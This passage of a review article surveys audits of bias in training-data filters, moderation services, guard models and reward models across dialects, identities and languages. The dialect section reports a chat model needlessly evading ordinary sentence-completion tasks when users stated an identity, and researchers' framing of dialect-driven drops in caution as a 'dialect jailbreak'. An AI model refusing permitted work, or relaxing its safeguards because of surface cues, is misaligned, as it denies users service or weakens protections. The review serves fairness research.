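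Deas and colleagues report standardised average scores, not the share of documents that each filter would remove. The gap in removal between dialects also depends on the filter's threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the average for African American English is half a standard deviation lower (an invented figure). A threshold that keeps 50% of documents in Standard American English would keep 31% of those in African American English. Stricter thresholds that keep 10% and 2% of the Standard American English documents would keep 3.7% and about 0.5% of the African American English ones. The ratio between the shares kept grows from 1.6 to almost 4, though the scores are the same.

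Deas and colleagues labelled about 0.18% of RedPajama-v2 as African American English, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text rated as educational. Other differences between the two corpora may also contribute to the gap.

Genre also affects which texts the filters keep. In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues ran the 16 filters on transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets, all associated with African American English. Eleven filters were most likely to keep the conversations, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But transcripts of everyday speech are rare on the web, so a filter that scores them well has few to keep. The experiment included no Standard American English texts, so it can't show whether a filter treats equivalent conversations in the two dialects alike.

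### How reliable are the dialect labels?

The main weakness of these results is the dialect model. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American English with a background in linguistics to read documents from C4 that the model had labelled as their dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the model had assigned a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The figure was lower at higher probabilities, falling to 30.9% between 0.8 and 0.9 and 23% above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names.

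The test of 16 filters used only documents that a model gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being in African American English. If the labels are as poor in RedPajama-v2 as in C4, about 70% of the "African American English" sample was not recognisably in the dialect. Some of it was probably junk that a good filter should remove. The 42% removal rate in C4 depends on the same model, so it has the same problem. Of the C4 texts that annotators did recognise as being in the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were posts by corporate accounts imitating the dialect.

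The samples also differed in length. The Standard American English documents from RedPajama-v2 were about 50% longer on average. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages scored higher on every model-based filter they tested except Wikipedia perplexity, so length could explain part of the gap between the dialects. Deas and colleagues compared different documents rather than matched pairs, which would have held content and length nearly constant.

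Evidence from grammar is less likely to be distorted by lists of rappers' names. Deas and colleagues used another model to detect 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he at home", in C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist made all of them rarer, especially the missing verb. So it probably does remove real African American English disproportionately, though the 42% figure is too uncertain to show by how much. The direction of the bias is fairly consistent across the newer filters, but how much of it is due to dialect itself is unknown.

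Speakers of the dialect may also want some of the texts removed. The annotators judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without the blocklist, but they barely agreed on which ones.

### Authors who describe themselves

Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the creators' stated jobs and locations, rather than inferring identity from dialect. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site, six that judged quality and four that identified English. To compare model-based filters that score on different scales, they looked at the pages each ranked in roughly the top 10%, as if only those were kept, and in roughly the bottom 10%, as if only those were removed.

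Quality classifiers sorted pages largely by topic. One modelled on GPT-3's filter put 37% of game developers' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the model-based quality filters. This fits an earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), which found that a replica of GPT-3's filter was more likely to rate American school newspaper articles as high quality if they came from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

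The language identifiers had a clearer geographical bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about equipment that filters tend to score low. But pages associated with Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some of the pages mixed languages, while others were in English but contained local names that the identifiers mistook for another language.

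The researchers expected organisations to score better than individuals because they have more money for editing, but almost every filter favoured individuals, even among pages on the same topic. For example, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers also expected a country's wealth to be related to its scores, but they found no significant relationship.

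*AboutMe* can't settle the question about African American English. Few people state their race on "about me" pages, so Lucy and colleagues did not study race. They also started with pages that one language identifier had scored as more likely than not to be English, which may have excluded the writing most at risk of being filtered out.

### CLIP and exclusion amplification

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the CLIP filter used for DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, kept the 30% whose image and text CLIP scored as most similar, and compared pass rates between groups.

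English captions passed the CLIP filter 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language, which raised their share of the pool from 35.5% to about 57%. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, even though CLIP is not a toxicity classifier.

Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to label gender in about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, although the pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points (roughly 29% for men and 25% for women). Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases like this, where an already under-represented group loses a larger share of its data and becomes more under-represented. As a check, they also grouped faces by their CLIP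 embeddings and found pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. Among people under 20, images labelled female were more common than those labelled male and also passed more often. White faces made up 66.8% of the images, so they should have passed often under exclusion amplification, but they passed less often than Black and Latino faces, and only Asian faces had a lower pass rate. The race labels came from comparing each image's CLIP embedding with photographs of people who had stated their race, so they reflect CLIP's associations as much as the people pictured.

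Race is hard to label even for people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators assigned perceived race or ethnicity to 648 images with an agreement of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their average agreement with the automated classifier was about the same, at 0.64.

Hong and colleagues also warn that differences in pass rates may not come from bias in CLIP. Images of some groups may be more common on websites with careful captions, and any filter that checks whether captions match images would pass them more often. Whatever the cause, the mix of images affects the models trained on them. Girrbach and colleagues studied LAION-400M, which its developers had also filtered with CLIP. A simple linear fit based on how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias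 in models trained on the data.

### Changes in filtering since these audits

Developers now disclose less about how they filter training data, so outsiders have less to audit. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms, without releasing the code or the results. Some, such as GPT-4's, don't mention filters for harmful content.

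Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people, and the direction of the gender gap depended on the type of filter. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% of the women's mentions and 44.6% of the men's. If the two filters act independently, a corpus built with both would keep about 64% of the women's mentions and 54% of the men's, although an audit of the blocklist alone would suggest that the corpus loses more of the women's.

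A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports that among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the same blocklist flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. These percentages show which filter was responsible for a group's flags, but not how often the filters flag that group's sentences overall. A separate list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

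Developers have also begun to prompt language models to rate the quality of training text, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This does not appear to solve the dialect problem, since at least five of the six rating-based filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave African American English the lower score. The ratings don't always improve the resulting model either. *FineVision* (2025) found its own prompted scores were not useful for filtering image-text data. It also cites earlier evidence that restricting such data to English harms performance for under-represented groups while raising scores on Western-centric benchmarks. A developer who checks only those benchmarks would see the English-only filter as an improvement.

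One alternative is to filter less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, filters its web pages using a quality classifier with a very low threshold, which should shrink the relative disadvantage of a dialect that scores badly. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests filtering different subgroups to different degrees. That would require group labels, which are unreliable for dialect and race.

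Mohri and colleagues go further and question whether quality filters are necessary. They trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained long enough on the unfiltered text did best. Some even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. If this holds at scale, discarding pages that merely look poor will reduce performance as well as diversity. But the largest sample had about 10 billion tokens, and they estimate that for the full archive of 240 trillion, using no filter would become the best choice only after around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They also measured success mainly on C4, educational web pages and synthetic text, so the experiments don't show how much unfiltered training would help with African American English.

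## Moderation classifiers and guard models

Developers use toxicity classifiers to filter training data, platforms run them on live posts, and chatbot operators use guard models to check questions and answers. These tools can fail a group by flagging its harmless messages or by missing abuse aimed at it. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because the tools classify a message by its surface form, such as its vocabulary and grammar, when they should classify it by what it does.

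### One cause, two errors

HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, includes the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you." A tool that relies on the word "queer" has to flag both, which silences people who use the word about themselves, or pass both, which leaves them unprotected. It will also miss insults that don't contain a word it looks for.

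Dixon and colleagues (2018) showed that classifiers learn to treat words naming a group as signs of toxicity, even in harmless text, if those words appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples. HateXplain, a common hate-speech dataset, has this imbalance. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of its sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. A classifier could therefore label 85% of those sentences correctly by flagging them all.

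Sap and colleagues similarly found label bias against African American English in 2019. That year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could learn both to flag Black speakers and to overlook abuse against them.

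Classifiers can avoid relying on particular words, though. In 2021, HateCheck tested four models, which handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues think the models had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but very few friendly slurs. If so, part of the remedy is to train on more examples of harmless speech from the groups concerned.

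The argument is weakest where it claims that over-flagging and missed harm affect the same people. Most evidence of over-flagging concerns dialects of English, while most evidence of missed harm concerns languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the connection is largely an inference. They also have a commercial interest in the connection, because the company they are tied to develops tools that look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. They have not tested whether such tools would be fairer.

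### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues looked for both errors in five commercial moderation services, sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table compares two of these. Civil Comments contains longer comments with explicit abuse, and ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements that mostly express hate without slurs.

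| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Civil Comments: miss rate | ToxiGen: false positive rate | ToxiGen: miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service missed more hate in ToxiGen, which has fewer telltale words. OpenAI's published miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful, because its published accuracy (70.3%) implies a miss rate of about 54% if the false positive rate is right. Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC on the same data was 82.9%. Its scores therefore usually ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, and many of the misses came from where the threshold was set.

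Totals like these can hide extreme results for one group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The services were also especially likely to miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, so they erred in both directions for this group. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "White", and the services were prone to miss hate against them. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too little abuse of Latino people for the services to learn to recognise it.

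They also estimated how much each word contributed to wrong decisions, and two of them sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 misses by hand. Counter-speech, which answers or quotes hate to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs made up 0% to 10%, and neutral sentences containing an identity term made up 6% to 27%. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. These shares depend on how common each kind of text was in the data, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. The datasets' labels were also imperfect. The two researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

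### Another audit with the opposite ranking

Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased in their word-swapping test, and Google's had the lowest AUC on all four of their datasets. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested both services along with Perspective and a service from Clarifai, mostly on comments labelled with the group they mentioned. They ranked Google's service as the fairest of the four and OpenAI's as the least fair.

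The conflict probably comes mainly from the measure. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged for each group and ignores whether the flags are correct. A tool that flags everything has a gap of zero, and so does one that flags at random, which the researchers used as their benchmark for fairness. Google's service flagged far more comments than the others, which leaves less room for a gap between groups. Demographic parity also penalises a tool for correctly flagging more comments about one group when more of them are abusive. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by repeating the comparison on comments expressing a negative attitude towards the group, but this comparison still doesn't count errors.

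Sexual orientation is a weak point across the audits. For OpenAI's service, the gap in flag rates was 13 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7 for gender and 5 for ethnicity. The size of such gaps also depends on the threshold. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer by their measure and Google's service became less fair.

### Five open systems in eleven languages

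Both of those audits used English text. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, all open, in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose cases native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The harmless cases look like hate, for example because they mention a group or quote an insult to condemn it. The hateful ones are demeaning statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, miss rate and AUC as percentages. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

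| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 53 / 61 / 43 | 4 / 100 / 48 | 0 / 100 / 50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 / 42 / 52 | 44 / 52 / 56 | 58 / 19 / 64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41 / 15 / 73 | 43 / 50 / 55 | 23 / 72 / 54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26 / 9 / 84 | 29 / 63 / 59 | 20 / 77 / 54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61 / 1 / 87 | 69 / 16 / 59 | 57 / 40 / 54 |

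The keyword list has no score to rank by, so its third figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases it caught and the share of harmless cases it passed. Individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 99% in English, 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

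The toxicity classifier could barely tell hateful cases from harmless ones in any of the eleven languages, but its errors differed by language because its scores ran much higher in some than in others. A typical harmless case scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of harmless cases in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of hateful cases in French and 25% in Portuguese.

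In nine of the eleven languages, average AUC rose from 65% with the small Qwen3Guard to 81% with both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, but it barely rose in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The larger Qwen3Guard was therefore better on average, but its performance varied more between languages. The gaps between languages in missed hate were too wide to be due to chance, while the gaps in false positives could have been due to chance for both larger models.

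PolyGuard comes closest to confirming that false positives and misses affect the same people. It flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and its miss rate in Arabic was almost three times as high as in any language except Hindi. But this result covers only one language in one system, and the excess of false positives could be due to chance.

Surface form also explains some of these failures better than others. It fits the keyword list, which caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", the same words that caused its false positives. But in romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hate and flagged few harmless cases, as a model would if it couldn't read the text. Sabadin and colleagues count this as judging by form too, but a definition that covers both failures is hard to disprove. The remedies also differ, since a model that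 can't read romanised Hindi needs training on it before it can learn what a message does.

The test also falls outside the intended task of all three guard models, which are built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not hate speech on social media. The cases are deliberately confusing, so error rates on everyday messages are probably lower. For Qwen3Guard, the researchers counted only the label "unsafe" as a flag. When they also counted "controversial", as the strict mode does, the small model flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten languages.

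In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on requests to a chatbot, which is closer to the models' intended use. They wrote requests for articles promoting false claims, translated them into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English, 50.3% in Urdu and 9.1% in Igbo. Many of the requests fall outside the model's harm categories, which helps to explain the low rates overall. But the requests had the same content in each language, so the categories can't explain the difference between English and Igbo. The first version of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% in English and 1.4% in Igbo, so the rate rose far more in English. The test included no harmless requests, so it is unclear whether Llama Guard 3 detects misinformation best in Urdu or just flags more of everything in that language.

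### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur can express solidarity or hate depending on who uses it, but a moderation tool usually has no information about the speaker and can misclassify the slur as a result. A 2021 study by Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Asking community members for the right answer is difficult because they may disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 21 annotators on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. All the annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they judged. Their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The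 researchers recruited the annotators through networks for AI researchers and don't claim that they represent their communities, but agreement was low even in this fairly similar group.

The annotators said whether they would report each post if the writer belonged to the community, and whether they would if the writer didn't. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an outsider. In effect, it scored posts by people using these words about themselves as if outsiders were using them as insults.

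*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested possible successors to Perspective on the same 300 posts, so its audit is not independent of the first. The researchers ran four moderation systems and four general language models, mostly from around 2024, and compared the results with the annotators' majority view. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. It was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, but the researchers point out that platforms increasingly reuse such tools.

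The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, which Chance and Chang describe as a disproportionate burden on Black users. However, annotators also agreed most about the b-word and least about the n-word. When annotators are split, the majority label can depend on who happened to take part, and even a good system can't match it reliably. The gap between the slurs may therefore come partly from the labels. Still, WildGuard flags almost every post containing a slur, however the word is used, and annotator disagreement doesn't excuse that.

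Rewriting the policy led to the same trade-off between the two errors. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, reads its policy as ordinary text, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory uses. This made ShieldGemma less likely to flag reclaimed slurs but more likely to miss real attacks.

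### Dialect, anger and refusals

None of these audits measured how often a guard model flags harmless messages in African American English, although over-flagging that dialect is the best-documented bias in older classifiers. The closest recent evidence comes from emotion detectors and chatbots' own refusals.

Companies use emotion detectors in hiring and to monitor well-being. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, scored tweets from Los Angeles for dialect density, a measure of how many features of African American English a text contains and how strong they are. They then collected emotion labels for 875 of them. SpanEmo, a popular detector, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets with low dialect density and 60% on tweets with high density. The rate also more than doubled for the three other leading models they tested, including GPT-4o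 mini. Across the full set of 2.7 million tweets, SpanEmo predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, though the correlation was modest (0.27).

Three African American speakers of the dialect labelled the high-density half of the sample, while the whole group of twelve annotators, nine of whom did not speak it, labelled the other half. This difference probably didn't create the gap in anger, because the dialect speakers generally saw more anger than the others did, which would reduce false positives on the high-density tweets. A bigger complication is that the measure of dialect density includes profanity and the n-word. The models' labels depended more on these features than the dialect speakers' labels did, so part of the dialect gap may be a reaction to swearing. The researchers also counted an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05,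 a low threshold that may help explain why SpanEmo's error rate was high even for tweets with few dialect features.

Dialect can make a model less cautious as well. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two chat models to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. They wrote the instruction in Standard American English, African American English or Singlish, or in Standard American English with a stated identity such as "Black male". One model never refused, but Google's Gemma 3 evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man and 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. The researchers call this drop a "dialect jailbreak".

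However, Gemma evaded only 95 of the plain Standard American English prompts, so African American English did not make it less cautious than usual. Stating an identity made it more evasive, and not only for Black users. The White and Singaporean identities together led to 848 evasions. Only Singlish reduced evasions below the usual level, to 16. Most of the evasions had little to do with safety. Gemma typically asked for the full prompt, and it explicitly refused only 38 times in the whole experiment.

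Answers to the dialect prompts were slightly more negative about the people they described than answers to plain Standard American English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish. Because the researchers used only one instruction per dialect, they can't separate the effect of the dialect from that of the instruction's wording. The study measured a chatbot's own caution, and a separate guard model might react differently.

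### What developers disclose

Developers of guard models report how many languages their tools cover (17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard), but these counts are a poor guide to accuracy. PolyGuard could hardly tell hateful cases from harmless ones in Arabic or Hindi, though both are among its training languages. Much of the multilingual training data for such models is machine-translated English, and Sabadin and colleagues point out that translated text differs from the way people write. An operator choosing a guard model would need the false positive rate and the miss rate for each language.

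Commercial services are harder to assess. Hartmann and colleagues audited five and found that the documentation for most disclosed very little about their models, training or fairness tests. Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective did not give the date of the current model, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an audit still applied. Google told customers not to depend on its scores for accuracy.

Perspective was the most open of the five, with published performance figures and advice on thresholds, but those figures overstated its performance. Its documentation reports an AUC of 97% to 99% on held-out data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 97.2% on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, but at the time of the audit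 it did not cover outside suppliers of moderation tools such as Jigsaw.

Newer systems also differ in how much of a decision an operator can inspect. Chance and Chang found that operators can read and edit ShieldGemma's policy, while WildGuard returns a yes or no without naming the kind of harm. Llama Guard 3 names a category from a public list, but it put reclaimed and derogatory slurs in mostly the same categories. OpenAI's service gives a score for each category but not the threshold for flagging content.

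According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will run only until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, including in tests of language models. Once it closes, outside researchers will no longer be able to rerun those measurements or check whether a replacement treats any group better than Perspective did.

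## Reward models

Toxicity classifiers and guard models learn from labels on single messages. A reward model learns from comparisons, in which someone reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. This difference affects how bias gets into the model and what its scores mean.

### From preference pairs to a score

Developers start with a pretrained language model, called the base model, and add a small output layer that turns its activations into one number. They then train the combined model on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The choices usually come from crowdworkers, but some datasets use upvotes on Reddit, and others assume that a strong language model's reply is better than a weak one's.

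Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the chosen reply scores *r*⁺ and the rejected reply scores *r*⁻, the probability that an annotator makes this choice is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻))).

Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log *P* over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when the rejected reply scores 2 points higher.

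The formula treats a preference for a dialect the same way as a preference for the more helpful reply. Suppose annotators see many pairs of equally helpful replies, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and pick the Standard American English reply 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when *P* is 0.6, so the reward model learns the annotators' bias and scores the Standard American English reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

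Bias can also come from the base model, or from a shortage of preference pairs in a dialect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) reports that some of ten open reward models had biases towards certain identity groups, and suggests that these may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. That would resemble the toxicity classifiers that learned to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse.

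### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every reply to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so training never sets a common scale across prompts. If a reply to one question scores 3 and a reply to another scores 4, the second isn't necessarily better.

This complicates any audit that changes the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman, or a Black or a White person, and kept the pairs in which that difference shouldn't affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a recent reward model from Skywork scored each answer under both versions. The researchers compared only answers that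 needed no rewording to fit the other version, so the reward model received the same answer twice. On average, the answer scored higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a White person.

In GRPO, a common method for training chatbots, developers sample several replies to one prompt and standardise their scores within that set. A bonus therefore affects the chatbot only if it differs between those replies, and here the gap was larger for answers that the language model had written for the male or White version of the prompt.

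Demir and colleagues then trained the small language model on this reward model's scores for 1,000 steps. To compare its answers for two groups, they swapped the demographic words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost the same. Afterwards, answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher than the swapped answers originally written for the other group, so the model had learned to answer the two groups differently. The model's fine-tuning data contained no references to people, which made its starting point unusually neutral, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary chatbots.

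### Dialect in the reply

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that checks whether a model scores the better of two replies higher. They removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 pairs, and used software rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. One set of rules changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" Another respells words to reflect pronunciation.

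All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them after correction for multiple testing. Some of the errors concern safety. One model gave the higher score to a refusal for the original question about the PIN, but to a reply that supplied the PIN "1234" when the question was translated.

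These figures don't isolate dialect. Mire and colleagues compared the translations with the originals, not with Standard American English that other rules had altered to a similar degree. Some of the 4 points may therefore be due to altered text in general, as in the test with paraphrased medical questions. The test also depends on the better reply remaining better after translation. Mire and colleagues checked this for only a limited number of examples, though the rules are meant to preserve meaning.

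A further experiment kept the prompt the same and changed only the dialect of the reply, which is the kind of comparison reward models learn to make. All 17 models gave the Standard American English reply a higher average score. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 for prompts in Standard American English and from 0.34 to 0.85 for prompts in African American English. If the differences are normally distributed, an effect of 0.85 means that the Standard American English reply scores higher in about 80% of pairs. Training on such scores would push a chatbot to answer in Standard American English whichever dialect the user writes in.

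Speakers of African American English may not mind a preference for replies in Standard American English. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard American English. This preference is easier to defend than lower accuracy on questions in African American English, because lower accuracy gives those users worse answers.

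The results were much less uniform on human-written text. Mire and colleagues combined 2,365 pairs, most of them the same tweets and crowdworkers' rewrites that Kondapally and colleagues later used. Six models scored the Standard American English versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some models reversed direction. Upstage's SOLAR scored Standard American English higher on the machine-translated text (*d* = 0.47) and African American English higher on the human-written text (*d* = 0.65).

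Mire and colleagues also used a dialect model to estimate how strongly each human-written text resembled African American English. For nine of the 17 reward models, scores fell as the resemblance increased. But these texts also differed in content, so this is weaker evidence than the matched pairs.

### Dialect in the question

Yang also tested ten newer reward models in the study that compared embeddings of the two dialects. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each in a Standard American English and an African American English version. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after each version.

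Eight of the ten models had an average score gap between the two dialects that was significantly different from zero, but the direction depended on the task. On average, the answer scored 0.43 points higher after the Standard American English version of an algorithm problem. It scored higher after the African American English version of a planning problem (by 0.14 points) or a logic problem (by 0.08 points). The gap for mathematics was not significant. Every model's gap reversed direction on at least one task, and no effect size was above 0.25.

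| Test | What changes | Direction | Effect size (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mire and colleagues, machine-translated text | Dialect of the text | All 17 models favour Standard American English | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written text | Dialect of the text, with no prompt | 6 favour Standard American English, 9 African American English, 2 neither | 0.34 in favour of Standard American English to 0.65 in favour of African American English |
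| Yang, reasoning problems | Dialect of the question only | Depends on the task | At most 0.25 either way |

Yang's results don't contradict a penalty on replies in African American English, because only the questions changed dialect. The results are also hard to interpret by themselves, because changing the question changes the prompt, and training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A gap of 0.43 points could be an offset that applies to every reply to the question, which would cancel out under GRPO. Scoring only one answer per question can't show whether dialect changes which answer scores higher. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues measures this, but it also changes the dialect of the replies.

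The way the texts were produced probably also explains part of the conflict. Speakers of the dialect who checked the respelling rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model may penalise odd spelling whatever dialect it represents, which would explain why all 17 models scored the machine-translated text lower but most didn't score human-written text lower. *One Bias After Another* (2026) offers other evidence that style matters. It reports that reward models can favour the writing style of particular families of language models, and that a simple correction can't remove this signal because it is too entangled with content.

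But in the human-written test, Mire and colleagues had to give reward models tweets with an empty prompt, although the models expect both a prompt and a reply. They acknowledge that nobody knows how this affects the scores, so the mixed result is poor evidence that reward models treat the two dialects equally.

The two studies also share no models, and one used mostly chat and safety questions while the other used reasoning problems. Yang's models are newer, so developers may have reduced the bias, but neither study can show this. A better test would ask speakers of African American English to write replies in both dialects to the same questions, and include equally unusual spellings of Standard American English as a control.

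Yang also scored isolated words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in the Standard American English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that the bias depends on context and doesn't come from the words themselves. However, none of these words is a sensible answer to the question, so the result is weak evidence of how the models score real replies.

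### Stereotypes that cancel out

A reward model that treats two dialects alike could still favour text that fits a stereotype. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model still implies a score for each reply, based on how much more probable the reply is under that model than under the model it started from.

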